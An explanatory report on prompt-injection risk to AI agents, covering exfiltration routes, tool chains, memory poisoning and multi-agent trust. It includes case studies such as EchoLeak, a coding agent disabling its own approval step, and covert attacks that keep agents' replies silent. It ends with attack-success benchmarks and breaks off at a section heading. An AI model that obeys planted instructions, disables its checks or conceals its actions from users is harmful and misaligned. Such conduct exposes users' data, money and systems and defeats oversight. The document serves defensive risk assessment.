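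The third capability is the easiest to overlook, as OpenAI's example of the customer's address in a web link showed. Willison adds that a tool that only loads images can also send data out, as can a link in the agent's reply if the user clicks it. When researchers have reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors have usually blocked the particular route the data took, without stopping the model from following the injected text. That is a reasonable fix for one product, but it does not help a customer who connects the product to other tools that can also send data out.

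Removing one of the three capabilities therefore blocks theft, but it may not prevent other harm. Willison imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them. If the assistant can't send anything, the forwarding fails but the deletion still works. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files, alter contracts or pay bills can do damage without an outgoing channel, and perhaps without access to private data. Only removing untrusted content would stop both theft and destruction, but an email assistant that can't read outside email is not much use. Meta's later "Rule of Two" addresses this gap by counting the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate.

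### Chains of tools

An assessor who considers each tool separately will also underestimate the worst outcome, because an attacker can combine them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for recent social media posts about a conference. One post that mentions the conference also contains an instruction to the assistant. The assistant reads the post with its social media tool, opens a local configuration file with its file tool, and sends the contents, including the keys to other services, with its email tool. The social media tool alone could not have opened the file. The attacker did not need to break into any tool or know what other files were on the computer.

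Zhao and colleagues then examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 publicly listed MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models through that standard. They found that an attacker could use 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) in such a chain, and that these were spread over 370 servers (27.2%). The census mainly shows that the necessary parts were common and mostly legitimate. It counted the tools available in 2025, not those people had installed, so it does not show how many users had a complete chain. The paper also discusses chains that end in running commands or writing files, which would do damage without sending any data out.

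Chains are also hard to spot while they run. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent with one tool that fetches web pages and another that converts files to text. The agent routinely reads files and fetches pages, so each call looks valid, and only the whole sequence shows that a web page caused a private file to leak. Each piece of data may also look harmless on its own. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the case of an agent combining a person's name, location and schedule from three separate sources into information a stalker could use.

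### Instructions that stay in memory

An injected instruction stays in the context even if the model ignores it the first time, and the model reads it again before every later tool call. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended agent on tasks with four rounds of tool use. They found that injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and zero in the fourth. Different tasks meet the injection at different points, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The pattern is plausible, though, because the model rereads an early injection more often and has more steps left in which to act on it.

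Many agents also have a long-term memory, which saves notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If an agent saves an attacker's instruction as a note, it may act on it in a later session that contains nothing hostile. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested this on five memory systems with 155 long tasks, each spread over several sessions. All five systems were susceptible, but the consequences varied considerably. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more readily makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison, and that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem.

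Memory complicates the worst-case rule because an agent can save a malicious instruction and act on it later, so the worst outcome depends on the tools it has at that point. Suppose an assistant that can only search files reads a hostile document in March and saves its instruction. In June the company gives the assistant a payment tool. The saved instruction can now cost the company money, even though the document looked harmless under the March assessment.

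### Agents that trust other agents

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, partly for safety. One agent might read the web and have no other powers, while a second receives its summaries and makes purchases. This separation protects the company only if the second agent treats the summaries as untrusted. Otherwise, as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes, an injection takes over the agent with few privileges, which sends a forged message that the agent with more privileges accepts as legitimate and acts on.

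The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners make the same general point about permissions: if agent A fully trusts agent B, anything that compromises B can affect A. The worst outcome for the web-reading agent therefore includes anything the purchasing agent can do, even though the web-reading agent has no purchasing tool.

### What the user gets to see

A user who notices a strange payment within minutes may be able to stop it, so the worst outcome depends partly on whether anyone notices the attack. Two papers from August 2026 suggest that an agent's own account of its work is a poor way to detect one.

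In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) divided successful injections into those the agent's final reply disclosed and those it did not, which they call covert. They used 949 pairings of a user's request with an attacker's goal, drawn from AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They first studied 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. The agent had stopped right after the attacker's action in 70.9% of disclosed cases, whereas in 67.7% of covert cases it had gone back to the user's request before replying. This is because agents of this type tend to report whatever they did last.

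Lee and colleagues then wrote an attack that steers the agent back to the user's request after it has done what the attacker wanted. They tried it on four models with no defences in place. The last column shows the share of successes that were covert.

| Model | Injection succeeded | Succeeded covertly | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
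| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

ChatInject, the attack that forges role markers, succeeded about as often on Llama (32.1%), but only 2.6% of attempts were covert. An attack that works well may therefore not stay hidden, though an attacker can design for both. Lee and colleagues tested five defences, with mixed results. When the model was told to ignore instructions in tool results, the attack's success rate on Qwen was 56.9%, slightly higher than with no defence, but the covert rate fell to 21.0%. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's request, cut the success rate on Qwen to 11.2%, but nearly all remaining successes were covert.

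These are older models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the replies as covert or not, and people checked only some of its classifications. The study also covered only the first reply, whereas a real user might discover the problem later or see the agent's steps on screen. But a model of any age writes its reply after reading the attacker's text, so the reply can't serve as an independent record of what the software did.

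The second study concerns data hidden inside a call the user wanted. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked models to draft a product offer through a tool call. The context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the model was not supposed to send. In most sessions it also included a memo, written as if by an attacker, claiming that the offer could not go ahead without those details. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy policy and ran each combination once on each of five DeepSeek and Claude models, making 120 sessions.

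The models put at least one forbidden detail into the call in 60 of the 120 sessions, and those calls contained 3.25 of the four details on average. Details leaked in 20 of the 30 sessions where the prompt stated no restriction and in 40 of the 90 where it did. The strictest policy, which was written to take precedence over any memo, reduced the count to 8 of 30. All eight leaks came from the three Claude models, and the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing under that policy.

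Nothing left the researchers' computer, because they captured each call before it ran. Some leaks may have had nothing to do with an attacker, because 20 of the 120 sessions contained no memo and Dong and colleagues report their results by policy rather than by pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, 20.8%, but the researchers looked for leaks only in the 14 of its 24 responses that contained a call the software could read. Still, the attack needed no chain of tools and no unexpected action. If an approval screen had shown only the tool's name, the user would have seen exactly the call they had requested.

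### One email, four assistants

Suppose an accounts manager at a manufacturing firm receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, with an invoice showing a new bank account number. The email also contains instructions for AI assistants to find the firm's contracts and send them to an outside address, pay the invoice today, and report that everything is in order. The firm could be using any of four assistants. To find the worst outcome, we assume that the model follows these instructions as far as its tools allow.

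With a **text-only summariser**, the manager pastes in the email and gets a summary. The model has no tools and can see only the email, so it cannot find or send any contracts. The worst outcome is a false summary stating that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details, which the manager believes and acts on. That could still be expensive. Similarly, in David C's recruitment example, a model that only scores CVs could get the wrong person an interview. But the firm loses money only if a person makes the payment, and its usual checks on new bank details still apply.

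**A read-only assistant** can search the manager's mailbox and the firm's shared files, and shows its answers as plain text. It can find the contracts but can only show them to the manager. The worst outcome is a more convincing false answer, because the assistant can now include the right order number and the name of the person who signed the contract. This holds only if the assistant has no way to send data out. If its chat window loads images from the web, for example, the contracts can leak through an image's address, and the firm should assess it as an assistant that can send data.

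**An assistant that can send mail.** Adding a sending tool completes the lethal trifecta. The assistant can send the attacker the contracts and anything else it finds, such as prices, staff records or passwords in old emails. The attacker can also request a password reset at another service the manager uses and have the assistant forward the link, so the damage can spread beyond the mailbox. The assistant can also email customers false bank details for the firm from the manager's real address. The worst outcome is a large theft of confidential data and fraud against the firm's customers, and the firm can't recall the documents or the emails.

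Suppose the firm replaces the email-sending tool with one that makes bank transfers, and the assistant pays the invoice into the attacker's account. If the tool can pay any account and has no limit below the firm's balance, an instruction to pay several invoices could take the money meant for wages and suppliers. The firm may never recover it, and the manager may see only a note that the day's invoices are in order. Removing the email tool does nothing to reduce this loss. It may not even prevent data theft, since a bank transfer usually carries a reference that the recipient can read and that is long enough to hold a password.

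## What have attacks on real systems done?

The accounts manager and the four assistants are invented, and their worst outcomes assume that the model obeys the attacker. Since 2025, researchers and attackers have caused several of the same outcomes on real products. In most of these cases a researcher attacked a test account and nobody was harmed, so this section sorts the cases by how much they prove. In a demonstrated flaw, researchers made an attack work on systems they controlled. In an attempted hostile use, someone aimed an injection at other people's systems, whether or not it worked. In a confirmed loss, a named victim suffered real harm, or an official record documents the harm.

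An incident counts as prompt injection only if the AI system received hostile input. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists the break-in among the month's agent incidents, but it was not prompt injection, because no outsider had planted an instruction for the agents to follow.

### A tool description that changed after approval

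In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could steal a user's WhatsApp messages through an AI assistant. The user had connected the assistant to two MCP servers. One was an unofficial but non-malicious server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a fact-of-the-day tool.

The model reads the description of every tool, so anyone who writes a description can add text to the model's input. In one attack, the attacker's server showed a harmless description when the user approved the tool, then replaced it with one containing instructions for misusing the WhatsApp tool. The assistant sent the user's message history to the attacker's number without needing to call the attacker's own tool.

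The user saw a request to approve the outgoing message, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text beyond the edge of the approval box, so the message looked ordinary unless the user scrolled sideways. WhatsApp had no bug to patch, and the legitimate server had carried out a valid call. The fix has to come from the software that connects the model to its tools, which can require fresh approval when a tool's description changes and show each message in full.

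### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. In June 2025 the research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could steal that information with a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", because text from outside the company made the model use information from inside it.

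The attacker's email contained instructions worded as if for a human reader. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, the attack evaded several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model then wrote a reply containing an image whose web address included the stolen information, which left the company when the chat window tried to load the image. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to open the email or click on anything.

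Copilot needed no tool for sending mail, because loading the image was enough, as in the earlier example of the read-only assistant.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers did not have to install anything, because Microsoft runs the service. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly on the assumption that the damage would stay within the vulnerable component.

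EchoLeak has been demonstrated, but there is no sign that criminals used it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also listed exploitation as "none", but it did so on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft's statement is probably better evidence, because the stolen data would have passed through a service whose records Microsoft could check.

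### A coding agent that could turn off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot is a separate Microsoft product that helps programmers write code. In agent mode, it can edit files and run commands, but it normally asks the programmer before running a command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the researcher who found the flaw, describes how an injection could turn off this approval step.

Copilot could edit a project's files without the programmer's approval, including the file that held Copilot's own settings. An attacker could hide an instruction in something Copilot read, such as a source file, and get it to turn off the setting that required approval for commands. Copilot would then run any command the attacker wanted, which gave the attacker control of the programmer's computer. An assessor would have been wrong to lower the risk score because of the approval step, since Copilot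 could turn that step off.

Microsoft published the flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and released a fix. In Visual Studio 2022, a Microsoft program for writing code, the first fixed version was 17.14.12, according to GCVE. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none" and the possible technical impact as "total", the same ratings EchoLeak received. But CISA judged that an attacker could automate the EchoLeak attack and not the Copilot one. That seems right, since anyone can send thousands of emails, while the Copilot attack requires a programmer to open a hostile project.

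In November 2025 another researcher announced on X that they had bypassed the repair and that Microsoft had issued a further fix under a new number, CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public posts about the flaw, reproduces the announcement.

### A software release hijacked through a bug report

The next case caused real damage. Cline makes a coding agent that programmers can download from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, the company set up a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. Cline admits in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line.

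The sorting agent had narrow permissions. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the passwords and tokens that Cline used to publish its software. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job did have access. An attacker could therefore proceed as follows:

1. File a bug report whose title contained an instruction to run the attacker's code.
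2. Use that code to fill the shared storage until GitHub deleted the legitimate files.
3. Leave tampered files in their place, under the names the nightly job expected.
4. Wait for the nightly job to load them, which would run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

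*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker noticed Khan's public test of the flaw before Khan announced it, then used the injection to steal the publishing secrets. Cline presents the incident as an example of what can go wrong when an agent has broad tool access. The attacker got in through text that an agent read, but the attack succeeded only because of several other mistakes, including the ignored report and the wrong token.

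*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. The title probably overstates the number of machines compromised, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package twice. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that the rest of the package was unchanged and that no user data was stolen. But the attacker chose what to install, and could have used the same token to deliver a password-stealing program to the same users in the same eight hours.

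Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using shared storage in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated job. These changes address the route from the sorting agent to the release, so they would help even if a future agent followed instructions in another hostile bug report.

### A wallet that took orders from a chatbot

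Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on X. Bankrbot, an agent made by another company, Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to Bankr's founder in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's posts alone controlled it.

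In May 2026 an attacker sent a Grok-linked crypto wallet a digital collectible that unlocked Bankrbot's tools for transferring money. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok's response amounted to an order to transfer 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency, and Bankrbot sent them to the attacker. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives estimates of their value from $150,000 to $200,000. It is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official view.

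Bankrbot worked as designed when it carried out an order from the account that controlled the wallet. The design did not account for the possibility that a stranger had dictated the order. Somebody lost money because one agent trusted another, which is the danger described earlier.

Bankr said about 80% of the funds were returned. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed the company's account, saying the attacker offered to return money only after community members had identified them. TodayOnChain reports that Bankr has since disabled transactions triggered by replies on X and now lets customers restrict what each access key can do and which IP addresses can use it.

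### The four disclosures of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 exposed one shared flaw. Only one is plainly prompt injection. The others involved a forged mouse click, a poisoned model, and the changing connectors that link assistants to other services.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested prompt injections that use an email to plant a false memory in agents that check a user's mail and save notes for later conversations. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false fact or preference, gave no hint of this in its reply, and acted differently in a later session because of the false memory.

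Since the attacker could not experiment on the victim, the researchers built imitation agents and trained a language model to write emails that fooled them. They then sent these emails, mixed in with ordinary messages, through a real mail server to the agents under test. OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 failed in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%). An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running on Sonnet 4.6 failed in 40 (71.4%). The attack also worked on other agents and against defences that filtered the input, retrained the model or restricted the surrounding system.

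Those rates are high for an attacker with a single attempt. But the inboxes and users were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that users see neither the agent's tool calls nor its saved notes. A user who reads the notes could find the false one and delete it, though probably few people read them. Some agents also check mail on a schedule while the user is away, so there may be no conversation in which the user could notice anything odd. A patch to one product cannot fix this, because such agents are meant to save useful information from email.

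A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, let other browser extensions start tasks by forging a user's click. The assistant offers nine ready-made tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task starts when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website, but the assistant did not check that a person had made the click. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it 7.7 out of 10 when the user had to approve the task and 9.6 when the user had turned approvals off.

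Manifold classified this as indirect prompt injection, but that is a loose use of the term because the attacker could only choose one of nine prompts that Anthropic had written, without adding to it, and the model was right to follow the prompt it received. According to The Hacker News (2026), the bug is in the extension, not the model. Making the model more resistant to hostile text would not fix it, and Manifold instead proposes changing one line of ordinary code. Anthropic had known about the flaw since 21 May, and the current version still contained it on 14 July.

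Other work published that month shows that the Copilot problem from 2025 persisted. Hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business AWS, rewrite its own settings and start a program controlled by the attacker. AWS fixed that flaw (CVE-2026-10591). According to Adversa AI, researchers also found two flaws in the coding program Cursor, each rated 9.8, that let injected text overwrite the part of Cursor meant to confine the agent.

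A demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, is closer to the Cline attack. The researchers put a note in a software library's introductory file suggesting that readers run a routine security check, which started a hidden program. When they asked coding agents in autonomous mode to review the library, the agents ran the check. The same note worked on four models from two companies, according to OpenMatter's *Industry Updates*. A company that uses an agent to vet outside code before installing it could therefore be attacked during the vetting.

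### August to December 2026

In October, Zenity Labs described an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, in which one successful injection could spread to a company's other agents. The researchers got a publicly accessible agent to use its web tool to request temporary AWS credentials from an internal address. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) explains that the credentials came with broad default permissions. An attacker with them could read the conversations of every other agent in the same account and region, copy their code, alter their memory or delete the agents.

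A customer service bot with almost no tools could therefore expose a company's finance agent. The flaw was demonstrated, but no victim has been reported. The most direct fix is to give each agent credentials that work only for its own data, so that an attacker could steal much less through the web tool.

In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* disclosed an attack similar to the forged click. It showed that a malicious browser extension could make Anthropic's desktop assistant run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, the feature that made this possible. Weizman argues that the underlying problem will remain because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

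Attackers outside the research community have also used prompt injection, sometimes for more modest purposes. In September, the Russia-aligned hacking group UAC-0099 hid a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The group presumably hoped that an AI system examining the script would refuse to continue when it reached the forbidden subject. It was trying to stop a defender's tool from working, not to take it over.

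In the most recent case, from the first week of December, a Chinese developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. Ordinary queries began to return errors containing instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company admitted sending the instructions and called them a measure against suspected automated abuse.

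The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop sending such prompts, but its admission is still useful to anyone deciding what to treat as untrusted content. The instructions came over a properly secured connection from the company's real servers, in answer to the agent's request, so a list of trusted suppliers would have let them through.

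### How many confirmed losses?

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of evidence they provide.

| Date | System | Where the hostile input entered | What it misused or tried to misuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An assistant connected to WhatsApp | Tool description | Sending messages | Demonstrated flaw |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Search and image loading | Demonstrated flaw |
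| August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Text in a project | File editing, then commands | Demonstrated flaw |
| February 2026 | Cline's bug-sorting agent | Title of a bug report | Running commands | Confirmed loss |
| May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Post on X | Transferring cryptocurrency | Confirmed loss |
| July 2026 | OpenClaw and other personal agents | Email | Saving memories | Demonstrated flaw |
| July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Forged click | Reading mail and documents | Demonstrated flaw |
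| September 2026 | AI tools that analyse malware | Malicious script | The analysis itself | Attempted hostile use |
| October 2026 | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Prompt to a public agent | Web access and credentials | Demonstrated flaw |
| December 2026 | Agents using Alibaba Cloud | Error messages | Access to local data | Attempted use by a supplier |

Attacks have caused at least two confirmed losses to named victims, through Cline's hijacked release and the theft from Grok's wallet. Only the theft is known to have cost anyone money, and most of that money came back. A stricter count might leave out Cline, since the company found no stolen data. It still counts here because an outsider took control of the company's releases and put unwanted software on its customers' computers.

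The count of two is a minimum. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classifies attacks on Microsoft and Salesforce agents as real incidents in which data leaked. These may be further losses, but the count excludes them because the classification is AI-generated and there is no named victim to check it against.

### Does the short list mean the danger is small?

A sceptic could fairly say that the famous cases are mostly researchers' work. Aim Labs found EchoLeak, told Microsoft and waited for the patch, and CISA recorded no exploitation of either Copilot flaw. Millions of people have used these products for more than a year, yet the known losses are one theft and one unwanted program. Researchers also have a reason to choose dramatic settings, such as an agent with its approvals turned off. Criminals may have little need for prompt injection while people remain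 easy to deceive. According to ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* (2026), criminals still concentrate on human targets.

One part of this argument, that flaws were patched before they caused harm, is weaker than it was in 2025 because it does not describe cases in which vendors left reported flaws unfixed for weeks. Cline ignored a private report for more than five weeks. Claude for Chrome remained vulnerable almost eight weeks after Manifold's report. In August 2026, a researcher at Adversa showed that Grok could be made to decrypt hidden instructions on a web page and send the user's personal data to an attacker. xAI had known since June, but SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the attack still worked. None of these delays proves that anyone stole data.

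The list of losses is also probably incomplete. Outsiders could see both losses on it, because the wallet theft appeared on a public blockchain and the altered version of Cline in a public registry. If a company's assistant leaks contracts, there is no such public record, and the company's own logs and the agent's reply may not reveal the leak either. Even if the company discovers the leak, it may prefer not to disclose it.

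This reply has limits, because nobody can show that an attack happened if it left no trace. It also explains the lack of reported data theft better than the lack of reported theft of money, which victims usually notice. If criminals were regularly using injections to empty company bank accounts, more cases would probably be public by now.

The other answer to the sceptic is that attackers go where the opportunities are, and agents with money or publishing rights are fairly new. Both confirmed losses involved agents that accepted text from anyone on the internet and acted without a person's approval. Cline had set up its agent less than two months before the altered release appeared. Criminals are preparing for more such targets. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions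 from about $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Google and Forcepoint have also found instructions for AI agents planted on ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

An advertisement for a criminal tool does not show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it, and the small number of recorded losses is a good reason to doubt claims that such attacks are already routine. But an organisation deciding whether to deploy an agent has to estimate losses over the next year or more, and the agents in use by then will have more tools than those the present record covers. The record is less reassuring for a company about to connect a public inbox to a payment system, because few companies had done that during the period it covers.

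## How likely is an attack to succeed today?

A company that connects an agent to a public inbox has to estimate how often hostile text will reach the agent and how often the agent will act on it. Researchers have studied the second question much more, and they answer it with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. For the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most published rates are now between zero and about 10%. But the tests differ so much that two of them can produce rates twenty times apart for nearly the same model.

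### What a test measures

A test needs a user's task, a planted instruction, and a way to check whether the agent followed the instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the emails is fake marketing that contains the attacker's instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program then checks whether the agent made the tool call that marks that message as read, with the right arguments.

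Most of the competition's 41 scenarios also required the attack to stay hidden. A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack failed if any score was too low. If an agent marked the message as read and then told the user about the odd instruction, the attack would count as a failure even though the user's inbox had changed. The competition's success rates therefore leave out some attacks that did harm but did not stay hidden.

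The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and the paper sensibly reports the first. The much higher figures from Nasr and colleagues are based on broken scenarios, not successful attempts.

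### AgentDojo and its gaps

AgentDojo, from 2024, is the most common test for tool-calling agents. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work. Each case pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in a tool's output. Researchers also record how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes.

AgentDojo remains useful for comparing attacks under the same conditions. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software for language models, describes a June 2026 study that used 80 AgentDojo task pairs to compare two automated attackers. One adjusted its text using the model's internal calculations, while the other saw only the model's replies and reworded its text in response. The second was better at finding injections that worked, so keeping a model's internals secret offers little protection. Success also depended strongly on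 the model attacked, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

Dziemian and colleagues note that AgentDojo includes no coding agents and no agents that operate a computer through its screen. They add that it does not require an attack to stay hidden and that nobody regularly updates it with new scenarios. The lack of coding agents matters a good deal, since the bug-sorting agent at Cline could run commands and most of the coding flaws described earlier involved editing files.

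AgentDojo also misses attacks that build up over several sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested them. Its search ended in April 2026, and MemoryDojo, described earlier, does cover them. A company that tests an agent with long-term memory only on AgentDojo will not learn how well the agent resists these attacks, because the test ends too early.

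### The developers' own figures

Anthropic reports prompt-injection tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document where it publishes the model's safety results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*, no attack succeeded against the browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

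The first result is for Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own software, so it may not apply to other agents built on the same model. It is also imprecise: even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed about once in 10,000 direct tests and once in 35 indirect tests. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an email assistant.

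Google's models have been harder to compare. VentureBeat compared the three companies' disclosures in February 2026. Anthropic gave success rates for between 1 and 200 attempts, but OpenAI and Google did not, and for Gemini 3 Google reported only relative improvements over earlier models. A risk assessor can't use a relative improvement on its own, since a rate that has halved might have gone from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. The Google DeepMind experiment described earlier provides better evidence for Gemini 4, although its attackers were much more persistent than those in most tests.

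### Old numbers still in circulation

Much higher success rates from late 2025 and early 2026 no longer describe the best models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5 and up to 92% of the time against competing models. VentureBeat reported a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer, although every attack on the same model failed in a coding test.

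Attacks on leading models have quickly become less successful. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attack success rates of 80.41% for Opus 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview when each ran as a browser agent without extra safeguards. The first figure is out of date as a measure of the current risk from a leading model. But companies do not always use the leading model, and a business that chose a cheap one for its mail assistant may have an agent that fails far more often.

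### A test on office work

*FrontierBreach*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, tested 22 models on longer tasks of the kind companies give to agents, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It took the tasks from GDPval, a public collection of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. The table gives results for nine of the models, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error.

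| Model | Attack success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 49.5% | ±7.1 points |
| Beam 1.0 | 72.9% | ±6.3 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

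The margins of error for the top few models overlap, so their order may be partly luck, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be luck. Choosing Gemini 4 Carbon over Grok 4.5 would have cut the attack success rate in this test almost fortyfold, a larger reduction than most of the added defences discussed earlier achieved against adaptive attackers.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had reason to pick attacks that work. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive. Success rates against Opus 5 show how widely results can vary, from 0% in Anthropic's browser test to 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% in PromptArmor's. All three results could be correct, because the tasks, the attacks and the software around the model differed. A company's own agent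 will differ from all three test setups.

Changing one variable at a time can show what causes such gaps. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a study of 14 models, proposed a method in October that combines isolated variables with adaptive attacks. A buyer could apply the same idea by keeping its own tools and documents fixed and changing only the model.

### Public competitions

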